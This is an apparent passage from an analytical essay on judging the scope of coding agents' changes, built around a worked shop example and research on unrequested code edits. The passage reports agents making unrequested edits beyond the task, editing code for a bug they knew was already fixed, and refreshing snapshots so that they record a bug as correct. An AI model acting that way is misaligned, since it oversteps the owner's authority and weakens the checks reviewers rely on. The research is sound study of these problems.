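Agents also make the opposite mistake of leaving out formatting edits that are needed. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* lists correcting formatting and linter warnings among the typical fixes to agents' submitted work. A metric that discouraged all formatting edits would lead to more of these omissions.

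### Different versions and output that varies

Formatters sometimes change their style rules, so a newer release of Black may alter files that the previous one left alone. If the agent used a newer release than the project does, running that release on the original files shows that the extra changes are drift. The metric should then run the project's release to find the correct layout. Running only the project's release would show that the agent's layout was wrong, but not that the newer release caused it.

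Lockfiles also depend on the version of the package manager. When npm finds a lockfile from version 6 or earlier, it automatically adds missing information, even if the project's requirements haven't changed. Go's `go.sum` depends on the language version stated in `go.mod`, so after a change from 1.17 to 1.18, `go mod tidy` may record fewer checksums for the same libraries. According to npm's documentation, some options change which packages npm installs, so `npm ci` needs the same options as the `npm install` that created the lockfile.

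The owner may also ask for the tool to be upgraded. If the owner had asked the agent to move the shop to a new release of Black and reformat the code, the owner would want the new layout. The metric would then have to run the old release on the original files and the new release on the changed ones, because running the new release on both would label the requested work as drift.

A tool's output can vary even when its version and settings stay the same, because some generators write the date into a file or list items in a different order each time. An evaluator can find these lines by running the tool twice on the same repository, then exclude them from both categories. If only the order differs, the evaluator can sort the items before comparing them.

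A package manager's output also depends on when it runs, because new releases keep appearing. If the metric runs `poetry update` on the original repository a month after the agent did, it may find 50 changed lines instead of 32. Both runs should use the registry, the public store of packages, as it was when the agent worked. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has an experimental option, `--publish-time`, that ignores packages published after a given time. The result is approximate, because the option accepts every package from registries that don't support it and doesn't restore releases withdrawn since then. A saved copy of the registry's data would be more reliable.

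### Generated files that somebody edited by hand

If the agent had typed the new signature into the stub file instead of running the generator, the edit would be fine as long as it matched the generator's output exactly. A metric can check this by running the generator on the agent's finished code and comparing the result with the file in the diff. A mismatch means the agent edited the file by hand, used a different version of the generator, or forgot to rerun it after a later change.

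The next run of the generator deletes any hand edits to a generated file. If the warehouse message needs a currency field and the agent adds it only to the generated Python file, the tests may pass, but the field disappears the next time a developer runs the compiler. The edit is in scope but in the wrong file, so the metric should report the change to the message description as missing.

A person may also have already edited the file by hand. For example, a developer might have corrected a type that the generator got wrong in the shop's stub. When the agent reruns the generator, the wrong type comes back. The two-run test correctly labels that change drift, since any run would have caused it. But the change also undoes the developer's work, so a reviewer needs to see it as a deletion and not as routine tool output. The agent should keep the correction or, if possible, move it to the generator's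 settings, where the next run can't remove it.

### Snapshots that record a bug

The two-run test shows what caused a change, but not whether the change is right. This matters most for snapshots, because refreshing them replaces the expected results of tests.

Suppose the shop has a snapshot of a printed invoice, and E1 again prints "$5" instead of "$5.00". Twelve amounts on the invoice change, and the snapshot test fails. The agent runs the refresh command, which records the twelve new amounts as correct, and the test passes.

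Refreshing the snapshot in the original repository changes nothing, so the two-run test classifies all twelve lines as consequences. But they are consequences of a fault in E1, and the refresh has the same effect as weakening twelve assertions. The rule for old assertions should therefore apply to each recorded value, which may change only if the request contradicts it. If the owner had asked for prices in the form "USD 5.00", every amount on the invoice would have to change, and the refresh would be legitimate.

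Refreshing is riskier than editing assertions by hand because one command can replace hundreds of values, including some that changed for unrelated reasons. E14, the unrequested rounding fix, might change another amount on the same invoice from $20.01 to $20.02. The refresh would record the new amount too, and the two-run test would count the line as a consequence because B contains E14.

A metric can avoid this by building B only from the requested edits and the edits it has traced to them. It then refreshes the snapshot, restores the remaining edits and refreshes the snapshot again. The $20.02 appears only after the last step, so it has the same status as E14. The same procedure works for other tools. For example, npm indents its lockfile to match the project file, so an agent that needlessly reindents the project file can cause npm to rewrite every indented line of the lockfile. The rewritten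 lines would appear only after the reindentation was restored.

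## Discretionary additions: what agents add unasked, and how much

The currency request and the tools together account for edits E1 to E12 in the shop's diff. The remaining edits, the null check in E13 and the rounding fix in E14, make up 7 of the 114 lines. In other diffs, edits like these two can outnumber the rest.

Two large experiments have measured how much models add. Zhu and colleagues found that many strong models change far more code than fixing a bug requires, while Goel and colleagues found that agents' code contains about as little surplus as developers' code.

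### Surplus measured against a known repair

Zhu and colleagues took their 400 functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with tests. They planted bugs such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or swapping `max` for `min`, and kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. In half of the tasks, the known repair changes a single *token*, the smallest meaningful piece of code, such as a name, number or operator.

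Each model received the problem's description and the broken function, with the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The score compares the corrupted function, C, with the known repair, G, and with the model's repair, M:

```
E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

Here d is a *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and layout don't count. E is the *excess*, which is 0 when the model's repair is the same size as the known one.

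Suppose a broken function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. If a model makes the same replacement and adds a 50-token input check, it has changed 51 tokens and its version has 150. Then d(M, C) is 51/150, or 0.34, and the excess is 0.33.

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the excess of passing repairs averaged 0.195. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, that is at least 21 changed tokens the repair didn't require. With reasoning turned on, the excess ranged from 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for GPT-5. A model can be good at fixing bugs and still make many unneeded changes. GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess was about 0.30, four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Larger models can also have a higher excess than smaller ones. In one family of open models, it rose from 0.108 in the version with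 14 billion parameters to 0.127 in the one with 32 billion.

GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to fix an off-by-one boundary in one function. The excess code validated the input, converted its data type, filtered out missing values and resampled the curve that the function works on. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60 per model.

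A large excess seems to make a repair harder to review. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority judged one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess in 95% of cases. But a large excess doesn't always mean that a repair contains unnecessary changes, since 17 of the 96 clear cases in the audit of high-excess repairs were valid alternative fixes.

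### Five kinds of addition

Zhu and colleagues sorted the additions into five kinds, and the examples in the table come from their study. The first column of figures covers only the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. The second is calculated from their figures for all 8,195 passing repairs by the same five models.

| Kind | Example | Share of high-excess repairs | Share of all passing repairs |
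|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks or fallbacks | The bug was in one condition, and the model added handling for JSON text, lists and single values | 64.2% | 25% |
| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again instead of patching it | The model replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops | 63.2% | 14% |
| Contract drift: different outputs or side effects | The function used to write one record per line, and now writes a single JSON list | 34.7% | 19% |
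| Feature accretion: unrequested plotting or reporting | A plot gained a legend, a grid and lines for the mean | 23.6% | 12% |
| Dependency fallback: backup resources or built-in data | The model added its own list of common words to ignore | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The shares in the first column add up to more than 100% because one repair can contain several kinds of addition. These repairs are extreme cases, about 6% of the passing ones. Slightly more than half of all passing repairs contained none of the five kinds.

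Contract drift moves from third place to second in the last column. It appears in 18% of the repairs with an excess above 0 but no more than 0.1, so a small diff can still change what a function returns. That figure is less certain than the others because GPT-5.5 did the labelling, and when five models labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed only moderately about contract drift and much better about the other kinds.

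Which of the top two kinds ranks first depends on whose repairs are in the sample. GPT-5.5 itself wrote 213 of the 530 high-excess repairs. Without them, defensive generalization falls to 53% and data-flow rewrites rise to 70%.

Some bugs lead to more additions than others. Wrong slice bounds, which select a section of a list that starts or ends one place off, led to an average excess of 0.353, although models fixed 87% of those functions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a single wrong token can look like evidence of missing checks, so the model treats the whole function as suspect. That would explain why defensive code is so common, but nobody has tested it directly.

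The same kinds of change could occur in the shop example. If `format_price` started printing "$5" instead of "$5.00", that would be contract drift. Adding a function that converts dollars to euros would be feature accretion, and adding a built-in table of currency symbols for use when the formatting library is missing would be a dependency fallback. A data-flow rewrite is harder to identify because the owner asked for `format_price` to work differently, and rewriting much of it may be a reasonable way to do that.

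### A clause that asks for less

Zhu and colleagues reran every model with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. The average excess fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of functions repaired rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the models hadn't needed the extra code to fix the bugs. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning nearly halved its excess, while Opus 4.7's, which was already small, barely changed.

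Other wordings can reduce the excess further. With the ordinary request, the small open model Qwen3-14B had an excess of 0.123. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced this to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines reduced it to 0.024. Neither lowered the share of functions the model repaired. Training can also reduce the excess. When Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model only to pass tests, its excess on unfamiliar kinds of bug was 0.189. When the reward also penalized excess, the figure was 0.050, and the model repaired more functions.

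These results don't show whether such an instruction would also suppress forced edits. Each task is a single function, with no callers in other files and no lockfile. The prompts also prohibited changes to the function's signature, default arguments or docstring, which are the usual causes of edits elsewhere. In the shop, an agent with the same instruction might drop E13. But it might also leave the reference page out of date, or give `currency` a default value to avoid editing the callers, even though the owner asked for a required argument.

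Evidence from whole repositories is less encouraging. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified and linked large patches to design choices such as repeated refinement and broad context. Prompts that asked for minimal patches made little difference. Shrinking finished patches with prompts and other existing methods reduced the number of solved tasks by between 49 and 217. Some of the removed code must have been necessary, but those totals don't show whether it was the fix itself or edits the fix required.

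### Extra edits in whole repositories

Agents' patches in the Microsoft study look bloated until someone separates the kinds of file. The table gives the median across models on SWE-bench Verified:

| Lines counted | Agents' lines for each developer line |
|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 |
| All files except tests | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The 2.33 in the first row is misleading because it counts the agents' tests but not the developers', so the third row is the better comparison. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their source patches. The developers did write tests, since SWE-bench accepts a change only if it also edited a test file, as *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* explains.

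Goel and colleagues use the term *extra edits* for all test edits plus every other unit that the task's tests don't need. What these consist of depends heavily on the tasks:

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Other | 5% | 4% |

Extra edits can include expected edits as well as discretionary additions. E7, the shop's new test, and E8, its corrected reference page, would both appear in this table, although both are expected. Tests and documentation make up 74% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, but nobody has established how many of them were expected, so the 74% can't be read as an estimate of surplus.

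DeepSWE's tasks ask for new features, and its patches contain about six times as many units as those on SWE-bench Verified. An agent that writes more code has more chances to add something unrequested. It also writes more code that the tests may never run, so some of the 58% may be code the feature required.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in an agent's patch are unneeded. When the code units from all patches are pooled, which gives longer patches more weight, the share is about 26% for agents and 33% for developers. In longer agent patches, the unneeded share is therefore well above 11%.

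Agents wrote most of the unneeded code as part of the fix. Goel and colleagues traced each of the 3,987 unneeded code units to the step that last wrote or changed it. In 83% of cases, the agent was writing what it presented as its solution, which fits the pattern that Zhu and colleagues found in single functions. Only 154 units came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. A rule that made agents delete leftovers such as debugging messages before finishing would therefore remove little of the unneeded code.

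### What the unneeded code does

Unneeded code usually changes how the program behaves, so a reviewer can't simply ignore it. Goel and colleagues ran behavioural probes on 3,559 unneeded units and found that reverting the unit changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. Such a unit might raise a new error or suppress an existing one when the input differs slightly from the example in the bug report. The other 11%, which included guards that did nothing and checks that repeated earlier ones, had no effect that the probes could detect.

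The 89% depends somewhat on which model writes and judges the probes. Of the 388 units that both models examined, GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in behaviour for 89% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 81%. As a control, Goel and colleagues ran probes on 112 units that the tests did need, and detected a change in every one.

A unit that changes the program's behaviour isn't necessarily surplus, because the developer's program may behave the same way. For 1,586 of the probed units (44.6%), however, the developer's program behaved as if the unit weren't there. These are about a tenth of all the code units that agents wrote, and they are the best available count of unrequested changes in behaviour on these tasks.

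Even that count is approximate, because it includes edits that handle an odd input sensibly but differently from how the developer did, and it leaves out any addition that shares a block with needed code.

### Some models add much more than others

The share of unneeded code varies widely between models. The percentages in this table are averages over each model's patches, judged by the tasks' own tests:

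| Model | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | Unneeded code | DeepSWE: tasks solved | Unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 10.0% | 67.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 8.8% | 49.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 11.1% | 67.3% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 21.1% | 68.1% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 7.8% | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 5.4% | 21.2% | 20.2% |

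Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solve almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Sonnet leaves 0.34. The coding agent seems to matter much less than the model. When Goel and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5's patches from different coding agents on the same tasks, the share of needed code differed by less than one percentage point.

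Across all 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved was almost unrelated to the share of its code that was needed. The Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.10. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. The correlation was only slightly weaker, at −0.52, when models were compared on the same tasks.

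The DeepSWE result may mean that stronger models add more unrequested code when they have a large feature to build, or that they implement the feature more thoroughly, including details that its tests don't check. The probes could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Goel and colleagues report them only for SWE-bench Verified. Developers' own patches on DeepSWE averaged 21.5% unneeded code by the same tests, which suggests that the tests leave a good deal unchecked. The comparison includes only 17 models, so neither explanation deserves much confidence.

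### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Zhu and colleagues compare a model's patch with the smallest known repair, which a model can hardly improve on. Goel and colleagues compare agents with developers, whose patches also contain more than the minimum, so both results can be true.

The studies also measure different things. Excess distance increases with every added token, while necessity precision scores each block as a whole. If the 60 new lines in GPT-5.4's repair formed a single block around the corrected boundary, reverting that block would bring the bug back, so the repair would get a perfect necessity score. The block method is therefore weakest on the data-flow rewrites that Zhu and colleagues found in 63% of the worst repairs, because those rewrites contain the repair itself. Single-unit patches are also common, making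 up 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's patches.

This weakness probably doesn't hide an enormous surplus on SWE-bench Verified, though. If agents regularly put 60-line rewrites inside single blocks, they would write far more code than developers do, but the median model writes 0.86 lines for every line developers write. A moderate surplus could still exist if agents write the necessary code more concisely than developers do.

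The task setup may also matter. Zhu and colleagues told their models to "fix and complete" a function and return all of it in one reply. A model that has to reproduce every line can easily change a few. The agents in the Microsoft study edited existing files, mostly by replacing selected passages, which left the rest of the code unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues' main comparison also includes none of Goel and colleagues' 18 models, which are mostly newer. Newer models may add less, but Zhu and colleagues saw no steady improvement from one release to the next. Running one set of models on the same tasks with both measures would show how much each explanation contributes, but neither study did that.

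The two methods are complementary for measuring scope. Comparison with a minimal repair can detect extra changes inside a block, but everyday requests don't come with a reference repair. The removal test doesn't need one, but it misses extra changes mixed into the requested edit.

### When the right diff is empty

Most of the effort in both studies goes into deciding which edits were necessary. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* avoids this problem with a benchmark called FixedBench, which uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the developer's fix is already applied when the agent starts, but the agent still receives the old bug report. The same situation arises in practice when someone fixes a bug and nobody closes the report.

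Since the bug is gone, no code edit can carry out the request or result from an edit that does. Every code change is therefore a discretionary addition, and the evaluator can establish this without a removal test or a dependence analysis.

Five models changed the code in 35% to 65% of tasks, even though the fix was the latest commit in the project's history and the agents could run the tests. Two of the models also worked without the history or a prepared test environment, and both changed the code more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50% of tasks, up from 35%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 47.5%, up from 39.5%.

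In the study, GPT-5.4 labelled the recorded actions of Sonnet 4.6. In 87% of the runs that ended with a code change, the agent fixed something other than the reported bug. In 47%, it made an edit that had no effect on the program's behaviour, although this figure is probably too high because GPT-5.4 used that label more often than human annotators did. In 26%, the agent recognised that the bug was already fixed but changed the code anyway.

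Instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often each model edited the code:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 19.5% | 11.5% |

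Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Telling them explicitly that an empty diff was an acceptable result did help. The study attributes this to training on tasks that nearly always require a change, which is plausible, but it didn't examine the training.

The last instruction can also discourage necessary edits. The study gave the agents another 150 tasks in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 29% of these when it had only the bug report, and in 19% with the last instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share fell from 23% to 6%. The single-function experiment could not have shown this effect. In these tasks, however, the agents were leaving out the requested fix, not updates to callers or lockfiles. On ordinary tasks with an unfixed bug, the instruction did no measurable harm.

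FixedBench's 35% to 65% can't be compared directly with the Microsoft study's 11%. FixedBench reports the share of tasks with any code edit, so a one-line guard counts as much as a rewritten module. The Microsoft figure is a share of blocks in patches for bugs that did need fixing. FixedBench also excludes test edits, and Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69% of the runs in which it left the code alone. Those tests are discretionary too, since no requested edit required them, but many maintainers would welcome a test for a recently fixed bug.

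### The null check in E13

E13 adds five lines to `discount_label`, a function next to `format_price`:

```diff
  def discount_label(discount):
+     # Orders without a discount would crash here,
+     # so return an empty label for them.
+     if discount is None:
+         return ""
+
      return f"{discount.percent}% off"
```

E13 is a discretionary addition of the defensive kind, and the metric should flag all five lines. The owner asked about currencies, not discounts, so the edit wasn't requested. All the checks pass without it, so it isn't necessary. It isn't an expected edit either, because no project rule calls for defensive code like this and the currency change doesn't make any existing text about discounts false.

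E13 is not entirely harmless. Before this edit, an order that had lost its discount through some other fault crashed the page, and somebody would have investigated. Now the label is blank, and the customer may pay full price without anyone noticing. The owner may still prefer that to a crash.

A request can also make a null check necessary. Suppose the shop didn't record currencies until last year, so `order.currency` is `None` for older orders. The old `format_price` printed those orders correctly. After the change, E2 passes `None` to the new library, and the page crashes. A check for a missing currency would then be part of the requested change, because the request created the case the check handles.

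A metric can distinguish the two by whether the missing value already caused the same failure before the agent started. A missing discount crashed `discount_label` in the old program, and the currency change did not make that more likely. A missing currency caused no failure until `format_price` began using the currency.

Defensive code inside `format_price` is harder to detect. If E1 also checked that `amount` is a number, although every caller already passes one, the check would be as discretionary as E13. But it would be in the same block as the requested edit, so computing the metric would require testing a version of E1 without the check, as with the unrequested rounding in a caller.

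## Nearby bugs and clean-up: when an optional edit is authorised

E14 has a better claim to be welcome than the null check, because it repairs a bug that costs the shop money. The bug is in the function that works out sales tax:

```diff
  def sales_tax(subtotal):
-     cents = int(subtotal * TAX_RATE * 100)
-     return cents / 100
+     cents = subtotal * TAX_RATE * 100
+     return round(cents) / 100
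```

The old code cuts off any fraction of a cent, and the new code rounds to the nearest cent. At a rate of 7%, the exact tax on $18.71 is $1.3097. The shop used to charge $1.30 and now charges $1.31, so the customer's total rises from $20.01 to $20.02.

The currency request doesn't mention tax or depend on it, so E14 is a discretionary addition. The agent may still have been right to make it, because the owner presumably doesn't want to undercharge tax.

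### The case for fixing it now

The argument for E14 is that the owner wants working code, the agent already understands the relevant part, and a later fix would take more work.

Anthropic accepts the premise about working code. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for one bug fix but probably wants all of the code to work. Anthropic concludes only that Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix) other bugs it notices". Pointing out the rounding bug also serves the owner's wish for working code, and it lets the owner check for consequences that the agent can't see. If the shop's accounting software also cuts off fractions, the two systems would disagree by a cent after E14. Or the shop may recalculate the tax when it refunds an old order, and pay back $1.31 to a customer who paid $1.30. The shop's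 tests don't cover either case.

The agent has also already read the function and worked out what is wrong, which whoever fixes the bug next month will have to do again. But most of this knowledge fits into a short note with the line, an example amount and a suggested fix. The agent often doesn't know the project's plans. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 562 rejected pull requests by agents and found that 142 duplicated work in another pull request. An agent that fixes a bug nobody mentioned may also duplicate work that somebody has already started.

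The reviewer may not have the context either. The shop's owner is ready to check a change to currencies, but with E14 they must also think about tax. Each extra topic in a diff gives the reviewer more surrounding code to consider, and reviewers do look beyond the changed lines. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests, so the problem isn't specific to agents.

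The premise about extra work is the hardest to rebut. A separate fix needs another session, another test run and another review, which is a lot of work for two lines. People also forget to act on notes. But E14 still needs review if it goes in the currency diff, where it is easy to overlook among 112 other lines. If the currency change causes trouble and the owner reverts it, they also lose the rounding fix. A separate commit would avoid most of these problems, though the owner would still have to review a change they hadn't asked for.

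The argument gives the agent a good reason to tell the owner about the bug, but a weak one to change what customers pay without the owner's approval. It is more convincing for edits that can't do much harm. Correcting a misspelt word in a comment is also optional, but it takes seconds to review, and few owners would want to be asked about it.

### Make the edit, report it, ask or leave it

The agent had four possible responses to the rounding bug:

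| Response | What happens to the bug | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Make the edit | It is gone, if the agent is right | An extra change to review, or one they overlook |
| Report it | It remains until somebody acts on the report | A few sentences to read and a decision to make later |
| Ask first | The owner decides straight away | An interruption, and a delay if they have walked away |
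| Leave it | It remains, and the owner doesn't know | Nothing now, but the shop goes on undercharging |

Reporting the bug suits E14 best. The agent could finish the currency change and add that `sales_tax` cuts off fractions of a cent, that the tax on an $18.71 order is therefore a cent too low, and that the agent has left this behaviour unchanged.

Asking makes more sense when the answer affects the requested work. What E2 should pass to `format_price` depends on whether the shop stores its prices in dollars, so asking about that could prevent a serious mistake. The rounding bug doesn't affect the currency change, so the agent has no reason to stop and ask about it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything.

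An agent can leave old quotation marks or an import that has been unused for years unmentioned, but it should report a bug that loses money. A metric based only on the diff can't distinguish an agent that reported the bug from one that noticed it and kept quiet or one that never noticed it. An evaluator who cares about the difference also has to read the agent's closing message.

An agent that makes the edit anyway should at least mention it there, so that the owner can find and revert it. Telling the owner afterwards doesn't authorise the edit, though.

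### The same bug in sibling code, dead code and refactoring

Suppose two functions, `sales_tax` and `shipping_tax`, have the same rounding fault. If the owner's request is "fix the rounding in sales_tax", the fault in `shipping_tax` is outside the request, and the agent should report it. If the request is "customers are paying a cent too little tax", both fixes are requested edits, because both functions contribute to the problem and the owner didn't say where it was.

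The agent has less reason to remove old dead code. The shop's code might still contain `format_price_old`, a function that nothing has used for years. Deleting it would be a discretionary addition, because the currency change didn't make it unused. Leaving it does no new harm, and in Python the agent can't be certain that nothing calls it.

*Refactoring* means restructuring code without changing what it does, and it is harder to judge when it makes the requested change easier. Suppose all three callers need to look up an order's currency, so the agent writes a small helper function and uses it in E2, E3 and E4. The metric should accept the helper because it has the same status as the library in E9. If the agent then rewrites eight other functions to use the helper, and none of them prints a price, the metric should flag those changes because no requested edit depends on them.

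Tracing dependences fails if the agent first rewrites the whole pricing module and then changes the currency handling in the new version. The requested edit then depends on the rewrite, so the whole rewrite would pass the metric. OpenAI wants each action to be proportionate to the objective, and an evaluator can apply that standard by writing the currency change directly in the old module. If a short direct version passes the same checks, the metric should flag the rewrite. This is stricter than the verdict on E9 because the library there does part of what the owner asked for, while the rewrite replaces working code. The drawback is that somebody has to write the direct version.

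### When the narrow edit is the mistake

An agent can also make its edit too narrow. Suppose the shop has one queue for returned parcels and another for the warehouse, and both share a function that reads priorities such as "normal" and "high". The owner asks the agent to "let staff mark returns as urgent".

If the shop's written policy allows urgent handling only for returns, the change belongs in the code for the returns queue. Adding "urgent" to the shared function would also let warehouse staff use "urgent", which the policy rules out.

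But the policy may require every queue to accept the same priorities. In that case, a special rule in the returns queue is too narrow. The warehouse queue would still reject "urgent", and the shop would define its priorities in two places. The right edit is to the shared function, even though the owner mentioned only returns and the edit also changes the warehouse queue.

If neither the request nor the repository shows which applies, both versions are plausible. Either might take only a few lines and would pass tests that check only the old priorities. This is a good reason to ask the owner, who has to decide whether the new priority is for one queue or for all of them. A metric that scores smaller diffs higher would reward the special rule in all three situations, including the one where it is wrong. Where the evidence supports neither version, the metric should mark the boundary as undetermined.

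### What can authorise an optional edit

An optional edit is authorised if somebody entitled to decide has allowed it in advance, most clearly in the request. If the owner had added "and fix any bugs you notice in the tax code", E14 would have been a requested edit. "Feel free to tidy up" is weaker because it permits edits without requiring them. A metric shouldn't count a permitted edit as surplus or its absence as a missing edit.

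Permission to make optional edits also has limits. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives the example of a user who asks for help with an essay's flow and probably doesn't want its content changed. By the same reasoning, a request to "tidy up" code permits changes to names and layout, but not to how much tax customers pay.

The repository can contain standing permission for optional edits. Many projects have a CONTRIBUTING file with rules for anyone who submits changes, and some have an AGENTS.md file with instructions for coding agents. A rule such as "fix any bug you find in a file you edit" would authorise E14 if `sales_tax` were in a file that the currency change had to edit. A rule of one change per pull request would forbid it. According to earlier research that Farrag cites, files written for agents most often cover conventions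 and architecture, so many of them may not address nearby bugs. A metric should use these files as they were before the agent started, or an agent could authorise its own additions by editing the rules.

Instructions in a repository differ in authority. Suppose the agent finds the comment "TODO: fix rounding" above `sales_tax`. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions in tool output unless somebody with more authority has delegated authority to them, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat them as information. An owner who puts an AGENTS.md file in the repository presumably wants agents to follow it. The TODO comment shows only that somebody once wanted the fix. Mentioning the comment makes a report of the bug more useful, but the comment doesn't make the fix part of the current task.

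Companies that make coding agents also give them standing instructions, which mostly restrict optional edits. In the October 2025 version of its instructions, OpenAI requires its models to keep to the scope agreed with the user, even when going beyond it would apparently benefit the user. If a wider scope would give much better results, the model should tell the user and ask for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to fix a memory leak in one function. The model adds the missing call that releases the memory, tells the user, and changes nothing else.

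Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells models never to pursue goals in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". That wording allows requested and forced edits. On a strict reading, it might exclude an expected edit such as E8, the corrected reference page, but OpenAI also tells models to consider the intent behind a request, which would allow it.

Models still have to fill in details the user left out, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges. Choosing which currency E2 passes is a detail of the requested change, but correcting the tax is a separate task.

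Anthropic is less strict about nearby bugs, since "not necessarily" leaves room for an agent to fix some of them. But Anthropic's suggested coding prompt, which limits changes to those requested or clearly necessary, would exclude E14. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so these documents show what a user can reasonably expect rather than what an agent will do.

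A company could instead instruct its agent to fix every bug it notices. That would authorise E14 only if the shop's owner knew about the instruction. If the company advertised the feature and the owner switched it on, the owner accepted the extra fixes. A hidden instruction wouldn't be enough, because the owner would have had no chance to refuse.

### A comparison with the law of agency

In the law of agency, an *agent* acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. In American law, the agent has authority to do what the principal asked for and also what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Somebody hired to sell a car may therefore advertise it and show it to buyers, but may not also sell the owner's bicycle, even for a good price.

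The rule fits most of the shop's edits. Updating the callers is necessary to the currency change and correcting the reference page is incidental to it, but the rounding fix is neither. A legal agent also generally has a duty to tell the principal about facts that matter to the work, which supports reporting the bug.

The comparison is less useful when the objective is vague. If the owner's objective is to add a currency argument, E14 is outside the agent's authority, but if it is to have a shop that charges correctly, E14 might be within that authority. The legal rule depends on how the agent reasonably understands the objective, so applying it still requires interpreting the request.

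The consequences also differ. Courts often have to decide whether a human agent's act binds the principal to a third party, as when the agent signs a contract without permission. A proposed diff usually binds nobody, because the owner can reject E14 before it reaches a customer. It mainly takes up the reviewer's attention, unless the coding agent can deploy its changes to the live shop by itself. A human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the owner can't sue a coding agent. Stricter limits on optional edits can partly make up for this lack of accountability, though the ease of reverting a diff is a reason not to make them too strict.

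### What reviewers do with mixed changes

Agents' pull requests often have more than one purpose. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (September 2025) compared pull requests made using Claude Code with others by the same developers in the same projects. Of the agent's 213 merged pull requests, 85 (39.9%) had more than one purpose, compared with 27 of 221 (12.2%) by people. The agent's pull requests also included refactoring more often (24.9% against 14.9%).

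The 39.9% is not a rate of unrequested edits. The most common combinations were tests with a new feature, a refactoring or a bug fix, and many of those tests may have been expected edits like E7. Even without E13 and E14, the shop's diff would count as having several purposes, because it changes a feature, tests, documentation and the project file. The developers may also have asked for several things at once. Every pull request in this sample was merged, so combining purposes doesn't prevent acceptance.

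The same study offers only weak evidence that size is a leading reason for rejection, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. Of 92 rejected pull requests, 59 had no explanation. Eleven lost out to a different solution, and reviewers rejected three for being too large, including one they closed in favour of smaller, more focused pull requests.

In the larger study by Ehsani and colleagues, which covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents, rejected ones also tended to be bigger, though the difference was modest. For a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the chance that the unmerged one has more changed lines is only 17 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. Size itself may not cause the rejections, since larger changes also have more chances to break a build.

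Ehsani and colleagues report that maintainers often ask for small pull requests with a single coherent change, and discourage combining real work with unrelated edits. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". But the researchers don't count these complaints. The closest category, unwanted features, includes excessive or unnecessary changes and accounts for 24 of the rejected pull requests. Another 228 closed without meaningful human review.

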